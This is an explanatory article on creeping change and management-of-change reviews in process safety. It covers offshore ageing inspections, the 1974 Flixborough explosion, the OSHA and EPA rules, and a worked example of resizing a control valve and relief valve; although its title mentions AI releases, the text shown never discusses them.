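# Creeping change and management-of-change reviews in process safety, and their use for AI releases

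## What is creeping change?

Creeping change is the build-up of small changes to an industrial installation, or to the way people run it, until they amount to a large change that nobody has assessed as a whole. The term comes from process safety, the branch of engineering concerned with fires, explosions and toxic releases at refineries, chemical works, gas terminals and offshore platforms. Companies run these sites for decades and alter them constantly. They may replace a pump with a bigger one, or leave a temporary patch on a pipe for years. Sometimes nobody assesses these changes. In other cases engineers assess and approve each one, but nobody assesses their combined effect. Either way, the plant can lose protection that its designers gave it, without anyone having decided to remove it.

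### A process plant and its safeguards

A process plant holds hazardous material in vessels, columns, tanks and pipes, and heats, compresses, separates or reacts it there. The material does little harm while it stays inside, so much of process safety consists of keeping it in and limiting the damage if it gets out.

Designers rarely rely on a single device for that job. In a vessel of gas under pressure, for example, a control system holds the pressure steady. If the pressure climbs anyway, an alarm sounds and an operator is supposed to act. If that fails, an automatic trip shuts off the feed, and if the pressure still rises, a relief valve opens and sends the gas somewhere safe. If gas escapes and catches fire, water-spray nozzles cool the vessel. All of these are safeguards, a term the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), an American industry body, uses for any device, system or action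 that interrupts the chain of events after something has gone wrong, or that mitigates the consequences. The operator's response to the alarm counts too, so a company can weaken a safeguard by cutting a shift as well as by removing a valve.

The size and setting of each safeguard depend on assumptions. For example, designers size a relief valve for the largest flow they calculate it will have to handle. A system's design basis is the set of stated conditions and assumptions for which engineers designed it and showed it to be safe. The design basis determines the safe operating limits, which are the upper and lower values of pressure, temperature, level, flow or composition within which operators may run the process. A structure can gradually outgrow its design basis. *Guidelines on the Management of Ageing and Life Extension* (2020), published by the UK offshore trade association OGUK, gives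 an example from outside the industry. The road bridge over the Firth of Forth in Scotland opened in 1964, and traffic on it grew little by little until it far exceeded the levels its designers had allowed for.

Before a plant starts up, a team studies what could go wrong in it. In a hazard identification study (HAZID), people from several disciplines work through a list of keywords and brainstorm the hazards that each one suggests. A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) is slower and more detailed. The team takes the piping and instrumentation diagram, the drawing of the plant's pipes, valves and instruments, and goes through it section by section, asking what would happen with no flow, too much pressure, flow in the wrong direction and so on. For each deviation the members look for causes and consequences, and for the safeguards that would act. American practice uses process hazard analysis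 (PHA) as the general name for a systematic team study of this kind, and HAZOP is the commonest method. (British documents sometimes use the same initials for preliminary hazard analysis, an early step in design.)

The UK's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), lists six stages of HAZOP in *Plant modification / Change procedures*. The full study uses a "frozen" diagram, which the designers have stopped altering, and the last stage is a safety audit after a few months of operation. Industry uses management of change (MOC) to keep the hazard study valid as the plant departs from that diagram. JRC (2017), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes MOC as a process for reviewing and authorising proposed adjustments to a plant's design, operation or organisation. Somebody writes down the proposal, competent people consider its possible effects,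 and someone with the authority to decide approves or refuses it before work begins. HSE warns that a change may affect parts of the plant far from where it was made, and advises reviewers to consider all the parts it might affect.

*Learning from creeping changes* (Gyenes, 2020) describes how decades of alterations contributed to a refinery fire in June 2000. The fire started at a catalytic cracker, a unit that breaks heavy oil into lighter products. In the 1950s, the unit's builders fitted a tee-shaped pipe connection incorrectly. Insulation then hid the connection, and nobody corrected the layout drawings. Some time before 1986, the refinery altered the pipework nearby and removed a valve, which left the remaining pipe without adequate support. From 1996 the unit ran badly and had to be shut down and restarted more often, which stressed the pipe each time. In the eleven weeks before the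 fire, operators tried to start the unit 19 times and succeeded 7 times. The pipe then failed near the connection, probably from fatigue, and the escaping vapour ignited. Nobody was hurt. The site's safety report, revised in 1997/98, had judged the unit's controls adequate to prevent a major accident.

### How the term gained currency

The phrase "creeping change" was already in use after the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot in England. Writing in *Offshore*, Cooper and Brooker, two lawyers who had worked on the prosecution, list a failure to identify and manage creeping change among the explosion's underlying causes. An HSE inspection programme on ageing offshore installations, Key Programme 4 (KP4), brought the term into wide use. By then, half of the UK's fixed North Sea platforms had reached or passed their design life and were still producing, according to Energy Voice's *HSE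 reveal North Sea findings*. HSE held that older platforms could run safely with proper maintenance. Its *Ageing and life extension of offshore installations* explains that inspectors aimed to find out whether companies were managing the risks of ageing effectively. The inspections ran from 2011 to 2013 and covered 33 installations.

HSE published the results in 2014. The main finding on creeping change, as Goff, Wilday and Holroyd report in *Creeping Changes* (2015), was that the industry had insufficient systems to deal with it. The three worked at HSE's research laboratory, which had helped to analyse the inspection data, and later British work builds on their definition. In that definition, small changes accumulate, often unnoticed, into a significant one, and nobody has carried out a hazard identification study or a risk assessment because the changes come gradually. The Energy Institute,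 the professional body for the energy industry, then commissioned the same laboratory to develop a workshop method for finding such changes. The institute's *Guidance on applying a creeping change hazard identification (CCHAZID) methodology* (2017) describes them in much the same terms, as gradual, unseen and unplanned.

Both publications illustrate the definition with the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a patrol aircraft that exploded over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had leaked or overflowed after air-to-air refuelling and caught fire. Between 1983 and 2006, fuel leaks had risen fourfold, to around 40 a year. Nobody had plotted the trend, so the rise went unnoticed, and people who worked with large old aircraft had come to think of leaks as inevitable.

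Goff and colleagues also print photographs of offshore installations from an HSE programme on the condition of equipment, which ran from 2004 to 2007. One shows a temporary refuge, which is meant to shelter the crew from fire and keep out flammable gas for up to an hour. Its supporting structure had corroded until it could no longer carry the refuge's weight, and the refuge was propped on blocks. Gas would now enter it faster than the design allowed. Goff and colleagues point out that no company would install a refuge in that state, but it had deteriorated gradually and the people on board had come to treat it as normal. Another photograph shows a scaffolding pole that maintenance workers had put up directly in front of a water-spray nozzle meant to protect a pressure vessel in a fire.

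The pole is an awkward fit for a definition based on accumulation, since it is a single object that somebody put up at one time. The paper includes it because scaffolding on old installations tends to become semi-permanent, so a brief obstruction turns into a lasting loss of protection. The refuge is difficult for a different reason, because corrosion needs no decision but somebody must have decided to use the blocks. Creeping change often mixes slow decay with deliberate responses to it, and those responses can make the decay easier to tolerate.

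### Types of creeping change

After KP4, the laboratory ran workshops for people from the offshore industry, and Goff and colleagues sorted what they heard into types of creeping change. The Energy Institute adopted nearly the same list. The list is based on the participants' experience, so it shows where to look but not how common each type is.

The first type of creeping change is ageing, which includes obsolescence as well as corrosion and wear. Some companies keep repairing old equipment until they can no longer find spare parts or anyone who knows how to do the repair. Control systems are especially vulnerable to obsolescence because replacement circuit boards may no longer exist.

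Process changes are changes in the composition, temperature or pressure of what flows through the equipment. Offshore, the reservoir causes some of them, for instance when the fluid from the well contains more hydrogen sulphide than it used to. A fall in pressure can create less obvious hazards, because slower flow can let solids settle or leave stagnant pockets. Alarm and trip settings also need updating as the fluids change, but this does not always happen.

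As an example of a change to equipment and structures, the workshop delegates described some offshore cranes that needed repair to keep their rating for lifting people. The companies lowered the rating instead, which was cheaper and, by itself, safe, since the cranes would no longer carry anyone. But when the companies later needed to move people off the installation to another vessel, they had one fewer way to do it.

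Changes of management or ownership can lose information about the installation, because sellers fail to hand it over and the people who knew its history move on. But delegates thought that a new owner's "fresh pair of eyes" often noticed deterioration that the old crew had stopped seeing. Even without a sale, knowledge of the older systems is lost when experienced staff leave and contractors take over.

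Cultural change is the hardest type to define. The delegates complained mainly of a "deferral culture", in which managers choose quick fixes and put off lasting repairs without considering the combined effect of those fixes. One of their examples was a fire-water system that soon blocks again each time it is cleared, because nobody investigates the cause. People can also gradually stop following written procedures as these come to seem outdated, until new starters learn the informal version as if it were the rule. The sociologist Diane Vaughan uses the term "normalization of deviance" for the general pattern, in which people come to accept a departure from a standard because nothing bad has followed.

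### Unassessed changes and approved changes

One other type on the list does not match the definition. The Energy Institute includes cases with many or cumulative management-of-change (MOC) reviews, "especially where their interaction is unclear". A change that has been through MOC has been seen and planned, and *Development of a Creeping Change HAZID Methodology* (Goff and Holroyd, 2017) defines MOC as the process for managing planned changes. However, the combined effect of several such changes can remain unseen and unplanned. Goff and colleagues likewise write that multiple MOC processes may cause creeping change by interacting with one another, if reviewers do not examine the effects carefully.

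The same entry on the list covers operational risk assessments, which offshore companies use to justify continued production while a safeguard is degraded. Suppose a platform has one such assessment for a faulty gas detector, another for a weakened fire wall and a third for a fire pump awaiting parts. A competent person may have examined each problem and found it tolerable for a time. The combined risk may still be intolerable, and Goff and colleagues concede that the cumulative effect can be hard to assess.

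Other writers define creeping change differently. Gyenes includes minor changes that people ignore or accept as the new norm, which can include changes they knew about and had even discussed. Kerin (2024), in *Process Safety — Manage The Only Constant*, separates deliberate change from creeping change and uses the second term only for slow deterioration. Under that definition, a long run of approved modifications counts as deliberate change, which MOC is supposed to have dealt with. The wider usage, which includes such modifications, is more helpful for understanding accidents, because a relief valve that has become too small for its duty is equally dangerous whether the extra flow built up unnoticed or came from five approved modifications.

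Changes that nobody assessed are harder to find because they leave little or nothing in the files. Holroyd, Chambers and colleagues (2025), in *Creeping Change Hazard Identification (CCHAZID) for Managing Major Accident Hazards*, give this lack of records as one reason why ordinary HAZID studies miss them. Another is that no single step may be large enough to prompt a formal review. To find such changes, somebody has to look at the plant, plot its leaks and failures over time, and ask the people who run it what has changed. An outsider may do this better than a member of the crew.

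Approved changes do have records, but these sit in separate files, so it is useful to put the approvals together and compare the resulting plant with its design basis. Kerin (2022), in *It All Adds up...the Impact of Cumulative Changes on Safety and Production*, describes an Australian case in which a series of changes to the way a refinery made aviation fuel let a corrosion inhibitor carry over into the product. A light aircraft lost all engine power just after take-off in December 1999, and the contamination grounded up to 5,000 aircraft. Kerin suggests that Delta HAZOP might have helped uncover the problem, because the technique is used to examine the system more holistically and look for the effects of cumulative changes, which a guideword study may miss.

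A check designed to find unassessed changes can miss risks from approved ones. The energy company E.ON worked with HSE to adapt the Energy Institute's workshop for its own UK generating sites. Holroyd and colleagues write that participants identify what has changed at a site and then ask how the company managed each change. If a change went through MOC, they don't discuss it further, because they assume the review dealt with its risks. E.ON periodically audits its MOC process, which gives some support to that assumption for individual changes but much less for their combined effect. Participants could therefore set aside each approved modification in a series without noticing that together the modifications exceed the design basis.

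## Why did the chemical industry begin to review plant changes?

By the early 1970s some chemical companies studied new designs for hazards. Turney (2014), in *Flixborough*, describes one method, HAZOP, as well established for designing new plant at ICI, then Britain's largest chemical company. Changes to existing plant got much less attention. According to CCPS's *Building Process Safety Culture* (2005), industry in 1974 generally had no mature practice of managing change. The accident that did most to alter this killed 28 people on 1 June 1974 at the Nypro works near Flixborough, in the east of England. Two months earlier, the company had replaced a cracked reactor with an improvised length of pipe.

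### The cracked reactor and the bypass

Nypro made caprolactam, a raw material for nylon. In one section of the works, cyclohexane, a liquid much like petrol, flowed through a row of six reactors at 155°C and about 8.6 bar. Cyclohexane boils at about 80°C at atmospheric pressure, so a large leak would turn to vapour at once. Each reactor stood 14 inches lower than the one before it, so the liquid flowed down the row by gravity. Short pipes, 28 inches in diameter, joined the reactors. Each pipe contained a bellows, a corrugated section that absorbs the movement as hot metal expands.

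The government appointed a Court of Inquiry, which heard 173 witnesses. Its report, the Department of Employment's *The Flixborough disaster* (1975), traces the events back to cooling water that staff had earlier sprayed on small cyclohexane leaks at reactor 5. The water contained nitrate, which can crack steel under stress, and the management did not know of the danger. The reactor had a mild steel shell with a thin stainless steel lining, which held the liquid in while a crack grew in the shell. When cyclohexane appeared on the outside, on the evening of 27 March 1974, the crack was about six feet long.

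Managers and engineers met the next morning and decided to remove reactor 5, connect reactor 4 directly to reactor 6 and restart with five reactors. Only one of them, the engineer for that area of the plant, was seriously concerned about restarting before anyone had found the cause of the crack or inspected the other reactors. The group treated the connection as a routine plumbing job and did not notice that its two ends would be at different heights. The court accepted that nobody knowingly took a risk with safety, but it had no doubt that the wish to resume production led the group to overlook the danger.

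The largest suitable pipe on the site was 20 inches across. Staff calculated that it could carry the flow, and that a straight pipe of that size could withstand the working pressure. But the pipe had to cover a drop in height, so the workshop welded three lengths into a dog-leg, with a sloping piece between two level ones, and bolted it between the two bellows left behind by the missing reactor. Nobody calculated the forces on the dog-leg or the bellows, and the only drawing was in chalk on the workshop floor. Nobody consulted the relevant British Standard or the bellows manufacturer's guide, which stated clearly that two bellows must not be used out of line in the same pipe unless the pipe is properly supported.

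The scaffold poles that held the assembly up while the fitters worked stayed in place as its only support. The area engineer had sketched a proper support, fixed to the base of the reactors, but nobody built it and he did not insist. The fitters then filled the system with nitrogen at 9 kg/cm² to check for leaks. The British Standard called for a strength test, normally with water, at 1.3 times the design pressure. The court thought such a test would almost certainly have broken the assembly and so averted the disaster. By 4 a.m. on 1 April, four days after the meeting, the plant was running again.

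The works engineer, a chartered mechanical engineer, might have stopped this, but he had left early in the year and Nypro had not yet replaced him. The services engineer, who was coordinating the department in the meantime, was qualified in electrical engineering, and the senior managers were chemical engineers. Nypro knew it was weak in mechanical engineering and had arranged for its staff to consult an experienced engineer from the National Coal Board, which owned 45% of the company. Nobody consulted him about the bypass. He told the court that he would have insisted on inspecting the other reactors first, which would have kept the plant shut for several days and given people time to think about the pipe.

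The bypass worked for about two months without trouble. People often glanced at it, and one witness saw the pipe lift slightly off its supports under pressure, but nobody examined it closely. On 29 May the company shut the plant down to repair a leak elsewhere. During the restart, at 4.53 p.m. on Saturday 1 June, the bypass tore away and left two 28-inch openings in the reactors. The vapour cloud exploded with the force of 15 to 45 tons of TNT. The dead included all 18 people in the control room. The explosion also destroyed the main office block, which was empty because it was a weekend.

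### How the bypass could fail

A bellows is flexible along its length, so it cannot resist the force that the pressure inside it exerts in that direction. This force equals the pressure multiplied by the effective cross-sectional area of the bellows, and at working pressure it was about 38 tonnes at each end of the bypass. The two forces would have cancelled out in a straight pipe, but in the dog-leg one acted higher than the other, so together they exerted a turning force on the pipe.

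If the two pushes are a vertical distance 2e apart, their turning moment is 2PAe. With nothing else to hold the pipe, the bellows had to resist this moment by pushing sideways. Their centres were 2L apart, so each had to push with a force of F = PAe/L, or about 2.8 tonnes in normal operation. Bellows are not meant to take any sideways force, and enough of it makes them suddenly and permanently lose their shape, which engineers call squirm. The same forces also bent the pipe at the welded joints of the dog-leg.

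According to Turney's *Flixborough 50 Years On*, the bellows were highly likely to squirm and fail at 10.3 to 10.4 barg (bar above atmospheric pressure). The relief valves were set at 11.0 barg, so the bypass could burst before they opened. The valves worked as designed, but they no longer protected the weakest part of the system.

By the court's figures, squirm could begin anywhere between about 8.6 and 10.3 kg/cm², depending on the stiffness of the bellows and the temperature. When investigators built a full-size replica on the site, both bellows squirmed at 9.8 kg/cm² but stayed gas-tight, and the assembly burst only at 14.6. David Newland, a professor of engineering at Sheffield, explained how the original could have behaved differently. As the lower bellows gave way, the pipe would swing and gather speed. If it was moving fast enough when the bellows reached the end of their travel,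 its momentum would fold it at the lower joint and tear the bellows off. Stiff bellows were more dangerous than soft ones because they withstood a higher pressure and then gave way with more energy. The replica's bellows were softer than average.

Newland estimated that squirm had a low chance of leading to rupture at 9.1 to 9.3 kg/cm², an even chance at 9.7 to 9.9, and a high chance at 10.4 to 10.6. The last range is close to Turney's figure. Nobody knows what pressure the plant reached that afternoon, because the explosion destroyed the records and killed everyone in the control room. The court thought it quite possible that the pressure reached 9.2 or a little more, with the reactors hotter than they had been at the same pressure that morning. On the court's own figures, then, the bypass failed under conditions that made failure possible but unlikely.

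### Rival explanations

The court admitted this weakness. It called its explanation a probability that it would readily give up for a better one, and much of its report examines the main alternative. After the explosion, investigators found a 50-inch split in an 8-inch pipe close to the bypass, and two loose bolts on a valve in that pipe. Experts for Nypro and its insurers argued that the valve had leaked and the leak had caught fire. In their account, the flame heated the pipe until it split, and the escaping vapour caused a small explosion that knocked down the bypass.

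The court rejected this theory because it required a long series of improbable events. A flame hot enough to weaken the pipe would have set off the water sprays, whose heat sensor was about a foot above the valve. It would also have melted the aluminium box around the valve, and the theory depended on the box staying intact to direct the flame. The court found that the fires after the main explosion better explained the split. However, HSE's *Flixborough (Nypro UK) Explosion 1st June 1974* still lists a fire on the 8-inch pipe as a possible cause of the rupture.

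A later theory better explains why the bypass failed on that particular day. Ralph King, an industrial chemist, suggested in 1975 that water had collected in the reactors, then mixed suddenly with the hot cyclohexane and flashed into steam. In experiments that HSE commissioned in 2000, Tim Snee measured a pressure rise of almost 4 bar when the two liquids mixed. Turney notes that under start-up conditions such a rise could have taken the pressure past the relief valve setting. The court had looked for a sudden internal event and excluded the ones suggested to it, but it described only two, a decomposition of peroxides and an accidental surge of nitrogen. Snee's result shows that water could have produced enough pressure, though it doesn't show that this happened on 1 June.

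Which theory is right matters less for controlling modifications than for the history of the accident, because in each one the bypass was weak enough to fail under a load that the original plant should have survived. King himself thought the pressure surge would probably not have ruptured a well-designed and well-built plant.

### The smaller changes before it

Flixborough mainly involved one large modification, a bypass that nobody assessed. It was not creeping change, because the staff designed, built and fitted the bypass within days and everyone on the site knew it was there. But several smaller changes led to the bypass or made it more dangerous, and nobody seems to have considered them together.

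The first was the spraying of nitrate-treated cooling water, without which reactor 5 might not have cracked. Mundy, in *Flixborough 50 Years On*, doubts that a review of the spraying would necessarily have spotted the danger. It would have needed both a chemist who understood the water treatment and an engineer who understood corrosion. Late in 1973, during an overtime ban by miners, Nypro also switched off the reactors' stirrers to save power. Output did not suffer, so the stirrers stayed off. If the water theory is right, switching them off mattered a great deal, because stirring would have helped to stop water from settling into a separate layer.

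The loss of the works engineer was an organisational change that Nypro did not choose. Turney observes that even a modern management-of-change procedure would not necessarily start a review when somebody resigns. He concludes that a company has to be able to cover such an absence at any time, by hiring consultants if necessary.

Operators had also started the plant in different ways. At least one technician let the pressure climb to 9.1 or 9.2 kg/cm² before releasing the excess, while others released it earlier. Mundy counts this among the departures from the start-up procedure that a company should manage as changes. The court saw nothing wrong with it, because the relief valves on the original plant would have dealt with any serious excess. Both views are reasonable, but the bypass had removed the safety margin that this practice relied on. On 1 June the operators also had a reason to release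 as little pressure as possible, because nitrogen was running short and each release lost some. After the April restart, workers had also wrapped the bypass in insulation, which made its metal hotter at a given reactor temperature and squirm more likely.

### From the inquiry to the 1992 rule

The Chief Inspector of Factories wrote to manufacturers ten days after the explosion. In April 1975, the court reported that a modification had destroyed the integrity of a well-designed plant. It recommended that companies design, build, test and maintain modifications to the same standard as the original plant, and that a competent person inspect and test a hazardous pressure system after any significant modification. British law already controlled modifications to steam boilers, and the court wanted similar controls for systems containing hazardous materials. Harold Walker, a junior employment minister,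 told the House of Commons that he was "astonished" to find such processes unregulated (Hansard, 1975). He promised urgent action, but Britain had no general regulations on pressure systems until 1989.

These recommendations would have caught the bypass, but they were less suited to changes that nobody recognises as engineering, such as spraying water on a leak. The court also regarded the disaster as a coincidence of unlikely errors that was very unlikely to recur, which gave companies little reason to look for a wider problem. Engineers in the industry went further. "Are your Plant Modifications Safe?", an article in the first issue of the *Loss Prevention Bulletin*, a British journal that began in the months after the explosion, advised every works to check spending proposals, however small, for unforeseen effects on relief systems, trips and other safeguards. It also recommended hazard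 and operability studies of minor modifications and of changes in materials, process conditions and operating procedures. Turney considers this very close to present-day management of change, and believes that such a system, combined with the court's recommendations, would almost certainly have prevented the disaster.

Meanwhile, the government had set up an Advisory Committee on Major Hazards to consider dangerous sites in general. Some hydrocarbon plants had grown tenfold in capacity in twenty years, and the authorities did not always know what a site held. Nypro had been storing more than 430,000 gallons of flammable liquids but was licensed to store only 8,500. This had no effect on the explosion, but the court said the licensing system was useless if it could allow this. The committee's work led to regulations that required companies to notify the authorities of sites handling hazardous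 substances.

European law also came to cover plant changes. In July 1976 a chemical works near Seveso, in northern Italy, released a cloud containing dioxin over the surrounding towns. Both accidents influenced the first Seveso Directive, which the European Community adopted in 1982. The directive required companies to revise their safety measures when a modification could significantly affect the risk of a major accident. Its replacement, adopted in 1996, required sites with larger quantities of dangerous substances to have procedures for planning modifications as part of a safety management system. Britain implemented the 1996 directive through the Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations (COMAH) of 1999.

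The United States had no comparable federal rule in the 1980s. The gas release at Bhopal, India, in December 1984 alarmed American companies, and the country's chemical engineering institute founded CCPS the following year. Pressure for regulation increased after two explosions in Texas, which killed 23 people at a Phillips plastics plant in Pasadena in October 1989 and 17 at an ARCO chemical plant in Channelview in July 1990. That November, Congress ordered the Department of Labor to issue a safety standard for chemical processes and to include written procedures for managing change in it. The department's Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) published the final rule on 24 February 1992, almost eighteen years after Flixborough.

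## What happens in a management-of-change review?

OSHA's process safety rule covers sites that hold more than a set quantity of certain toxic or reactive chemicals, or at least 10,000 pounds (4.5 tonnes) of flammable gas or liquid in one place. Its provision on management of change, 29 CFR 1910.119(l), is only a few sentences long because it lists the matters a company must address before making a change and lets the company decide how to address them. OSHA's *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals; Explosives and Blasting Agents* (1992) explains this choice by quoting a finding from the agency's own programme of chemical plant inspections that detailed technical specifications "tend to freeze technology" and would not ensure safety.

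### Which changes need a review

*Management of Change* (2004), part of a US Department of Energy handbook, reprints the provision. Employers must have written procedures for managing any change to the chemicals, technology, equipment or operating methods of a process that the rule covers, and any change to buildings or other facilities that affects such a process. The rule exempts only "replacements in kind", which it defines as replacements that satisfy the design specification. It sets no minimum size or cost, and a change intended to improve safety also needs a review.

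OSHA's *Compliance Guidelines and Recommendations for Process Safety Management (Nonmandatory)*, a nonbinding appendix to the rule, shows how broad this definition is. A new catalyst, a different raw material, an experiment or a higher production rate can change the process technology. Changes to equipment include revisions to a computer program and new alarm settings. Operators may adjust the process without approval within the limits in their operating procedures, but they need an approved change to run it outside those limits.

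The exemption exists because maintenance crews replace worn parts constantly, and reviewing every identical gasket would achieve nothing. The boundary can be hard to see, though. AXA XL Risk Consulting's *Property Risk Consulting Guidelines*, written for the insurer's industrial clients, give examples. Fitting an identical valve is replacement in kind, while fitting a pump impeller of another size is a change. Replacing a rising-stem valve with another type is also a change if the operating procedure specifies how many turns to open it. Moving a unit's maintenance shutdown from spring to autumn is in kind as long as the unit stays within its design run time. Postponing the shutdown beyond that time is a change, even though the equipment stays the same.

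These examples show why a fitter cannot settle the question by comparing the new part with the old one. The fitter has to check the new part against the specification, because the old part may not meet it. A later section describes how people misuse the exemption.

The rule does not mention staffing, but OSHA later advised that a reorganisation or a staffing cut can need a review if it affects the safety of the process.

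### The five matters

Before any change, the company's procedures must make sure that somebody addresses five matters:

- the technical basis for the change
- its impact on safety and health
- modifications to operating procedures
- the time period necessary for the change
- the authorization requirements

The Flixborough bypass shows what each of these can reveal. Nypro's technical basis was a calculation for a straight pipe, and a reviewer could have asked whether it applied to a dog-leg. The impact on safety included the forces on the bellows and the chance that the bellows would fail before the relief valves opened. A revised operating procedure could have stopped technicians from letting the pressure climb so high at start-up. The question about time would have made the managers decide how long to run the plant on an improvised pipe. Nobody on the site was competent to authorize the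 mechanical design, and requiring a mechanical engineer's signature would have revealed this.

OSHA's guidelines suggest a form that also covers maintenance procedures, inspection and testing, electrical classification (the rating of areas where a spark could ignite gas) and the duration of a temporary change. Temporary changes go through the same procedure as permanent ones. The company should set a time limit for them and check that the plant returns to its original condition afterwards, because otherwise, OSHA warns, they may become permanent.

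### Training, records and the review before start-up

After approving a change, the company must inform and train the operators, maintenance workers and contractors whose work it affects before starting up the process or the affected part of it. The company must also revise any operating procedures the change makes out of date. It must update the process safety information, which is the written record of the plant's chemicals, technology and equipment, including the design basis of the relief system. OSHA's guidelines recommend keeping copies of changes where operators and PHA teams can find them.

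A pre-start-up safety review is a final check before hazardous chemicals enter new or modified equipment. The reviewers confirm that the construction matches the design specification, that adequate procedures for operation, maintenance and emergencies are in place, and that the operators have completed their training. For a modified facility, they also confirm that the change has met the MOC requirements.

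In the 1990 law, Congress told OSHA to require pre-start-up reviews of "all newly installed or modified equipment", but OSHA's rule requires one for a modified facility only if the modification is significant enough to change the process safety information. After a smaller change, a company can start up without this second check once it has completed the MOC procedure. Safety then depends more on the first review, and on whoever decided that the recorded information did not need to change.

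### Other rules and guidance

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has a matching requirement, 40 CFR 68.75, in its Risk Management Program. OSHA protects workers, while EPA's programme aims to prevent accidental releases that could harm people and the environment beyond the site. According to Mondaq's *RMP Rulemaking Redux* (2026), EPA based the requirements for Program 3, the strictest of its three levels, on OSHA's standard in 1996. The EPA text in J. J. Keller's *Management of change* (2024) has the same exemption and the same five matters, but it refers to the "owner or operator" instead of the employer and to "stationary sources" instead of facilities. One procedure can therefore satisfy both agencies.

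Europe's Seveso III Directive of 2012 keeps the earlier requirement for modification procedures, but it contains no list of questions and no exemption for replacement in kind. If a modification could have significant consequences for major-accident hazards, the company must review its safety management system and, at sites with the larger quantities of dangerous substances, its safety report. It must update these documents where necessary and inform the authorities before making the change. Britain has equivalent duties in its COMAH regulations of 2015, which it kept after leaving the European Union.

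Under this duty, the company must revisit its safety report, which covers the hazards of the whole site and is therefore much broader than a change form. But the duty applies only to significant modifications, so a company that assesses each modification separately could make a long series of minor ones without ever revisiting the report.

CCPS guidance, which includes a 2008 book on management of change, treats MOC as a system that a company has to design and maintain. The company decides in advance which kinds of change to review, and CCPS advises including changes in organisation and staffing. Reviewers then spend more effort on changes with greater potential for harm. The guidance covers much that the American rule does not specify, but companies are not legally required to follow it.

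### The rules in late 2026

Successive American administrations have rewritten parts of EPA's programme. The agency added requirements in 2017, withdrew or modified some of them in 2019 and restored many in 2024. In February 2026 it proposed to cut them back again. EPA's *Common Sense Approach to Chemical Accident Prevention Proposed Rule* (2026) describes the proposal as an effort to reduce regulatory burden and avoid duplicate requirements. In an August summary, *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026), the law firm Spencer Fane expected a final rule before the end of the year.

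The dispute mostly concerns other parts of the programme. Holland & Knight's *EPA's Proposed Rule Signals Rollback Of Chemical Safety Requirements* (2026) describes the main proposals, which would reduce duties to study safer technologies, to give information to the public and to let employees stop unsafe work. None of them concerns management of change. EPA also wants to bring its programme closer to OSHA's standard, which is a reason to keep the management-of-change section, because it already matches that standard.

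One EPA proposal could affect MOC indirectly. The 2024 rule requires some companies to bring in outside auditors, who could examine how a company had handled its changes. Mondaq gives the compliance date as May 2027. EPA has proposed either dropping this requirement or limiting it to sites with at least two reportable accidents in five years. In support of the older rules, the agency points out that reportable accidents fell from 147 in 2014 to 81 in 2023. Those rules include MOC, but a national total cannot show how much of the fall came from any one requirement.

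In September 2026 EPA also changed its rules on operating permits. The National Law Review's *What's New in New Source Review?* (2026) reports that the permits will no longer have to cover the Clean Air Act's general duty to operate safely, but will still have to cover the specific accident-prevention requirements, which include the MOC section.

OSHA has been deregulating too, but in other areas. Mondaq's *OSHA Announces Public Hearings This Summer For Over 20 Proposed Rules* (2026) lists proposals on subjects such as respirators, ladders and the colours of warning markings, but none on process safety. The 1992 MOC provision remains the American standard.

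### Larger internals for a control valve

An invented example shows how a review works. Gas at 40 barg flows through a control valve into a drum that runs at 5 barg. A relief valve set at the drum's design pressure of 8 barg protects it. The production department wants to raise the normal flow from 8,000 to 9,500 kg an hour. At that rate the control valve would be close to fully open, with little room left for adjustment, so the area's process engineer proposes a larger trim, the internal parts that determine how much gas the valve can pass. The valve body and the pipework would stay the same, and a technician could do the work in a day.

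The new trim has a different capacity from the one in the specification, so this is not replacement in kind, even though nobody would see a difference from the outside. The engineer fills in a change request that describes the new trim, explains why it is needed and gives the new normal flow. The site's MOC coordinator sends the request to the reviewers.

The most important check is whether the relief valve downstream is still large enough. If the controller fails, it may drive the control valve fully open. The designers sized the relief valve for this case, cautiously assuming that no gas could leave the drum by its normal outlet at the same time. The reviewer needs to calculate the flow through the fully open control valve and compare it with the relief valve's capacity of 12,500 kg an hour. Comparing that capacity with the new normal flow of 9,500 kg an hour would show nothing wrong, even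 if the relief valve were now too small for a controller failure.

The pressure drop across the valve is so large that the gas reaches the speed of sound inside it. In that condition, a lower pressure in the drum does not draw any more gas through. The flow W depends on the upstream pressure P, measured from vacuum, and on the valve's flow coefficient Cv, a standard measure of its capacity:

W = k × Cv × P

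Here k is a constant for the gas, its temperature and the type of valve. The old trim has a Cv of 20 and passes 11,000 kg an hour when fully open. The new one has a Cv of 30, so it passes 50% more, or 16,500 kg an hour. This is 4,000 kg an hour more than the relief valve can discharge at its rated pressure, which is 10% above its setting. A relief valve passes more gas as the pressure rises, so the pressure in the drum would level off, but only at about 12 barg, or 1.5 times the design pressure.

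The reviewers consider two solutions. A mechanical stop could prevent the control valve from opening beyond a Cv of 22, which would keep the maximum flow at 12,100 kg an hour. The stop is cheap, but a maintenance crew might later remove it without knowing that the relief valve depends on it. The reviewers prefer to fit a larger relief valve with a capacity of 19,000 kg an hour. Their other checks now have to cover both valves.

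| Reviewer | What the reviewer looks for | Result in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Process engineer | Flows and pressures in normal running and after a failure | The drum needs a larger relief valve |
| Mechanical engineer | Strength, vibration and the size of connecting pipes | The pipe to the relief valve is too narrow and could make the larger valve open and shut rapidly |
| Instrument engineer | Control, alarms and trips | The controller needs retuning and the high-flow alarm needs a new setting |
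| Operations supervisor | Procedures, training and the response to alarms | Each shift needs to learn the new limits before start-up |
| Maintenance supervisor | Spare parts, inspection and testing | The old trim must leave the store so that nobody refits it, and the relief valve needs a new test record |
| Safety engineer | Effects elsewhere and the need for a hazard study | The flare, which burns the discharged gas, must cope with the extra load when other relief valves open too |

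The American rule does not specify who must sign. For a complex or significant change, OSHA's guidelines suggest a hazard evaluation and approval by the operations, maintenance and safety departments. In this example, each reviewer signs for one part of the assessment after a short HAZOP of the drum and the flare connection. The operations manager then authorises the work. Someone other than the process engineer who proposed the change should also check the relief calculation, because the engineer has been thinking about throughput and may look only at the normal flow.

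The site fits the new parts during a shutdown. Before restarting, a small team walks along the pipework with the approved drawings. They read the capacity and set pressure on the relief valve's nameplate, confirm that the fitters have replaced the narrow pipe, test the alarm and check the training records. If the larger relief valve arrives late, the old trim stays in. After start-up, the coordinator keeps the file open until the engineers have corrected the drawings, the relief calculation and the spare-parts list, so that the next reviewer has figures that match the modified plant.

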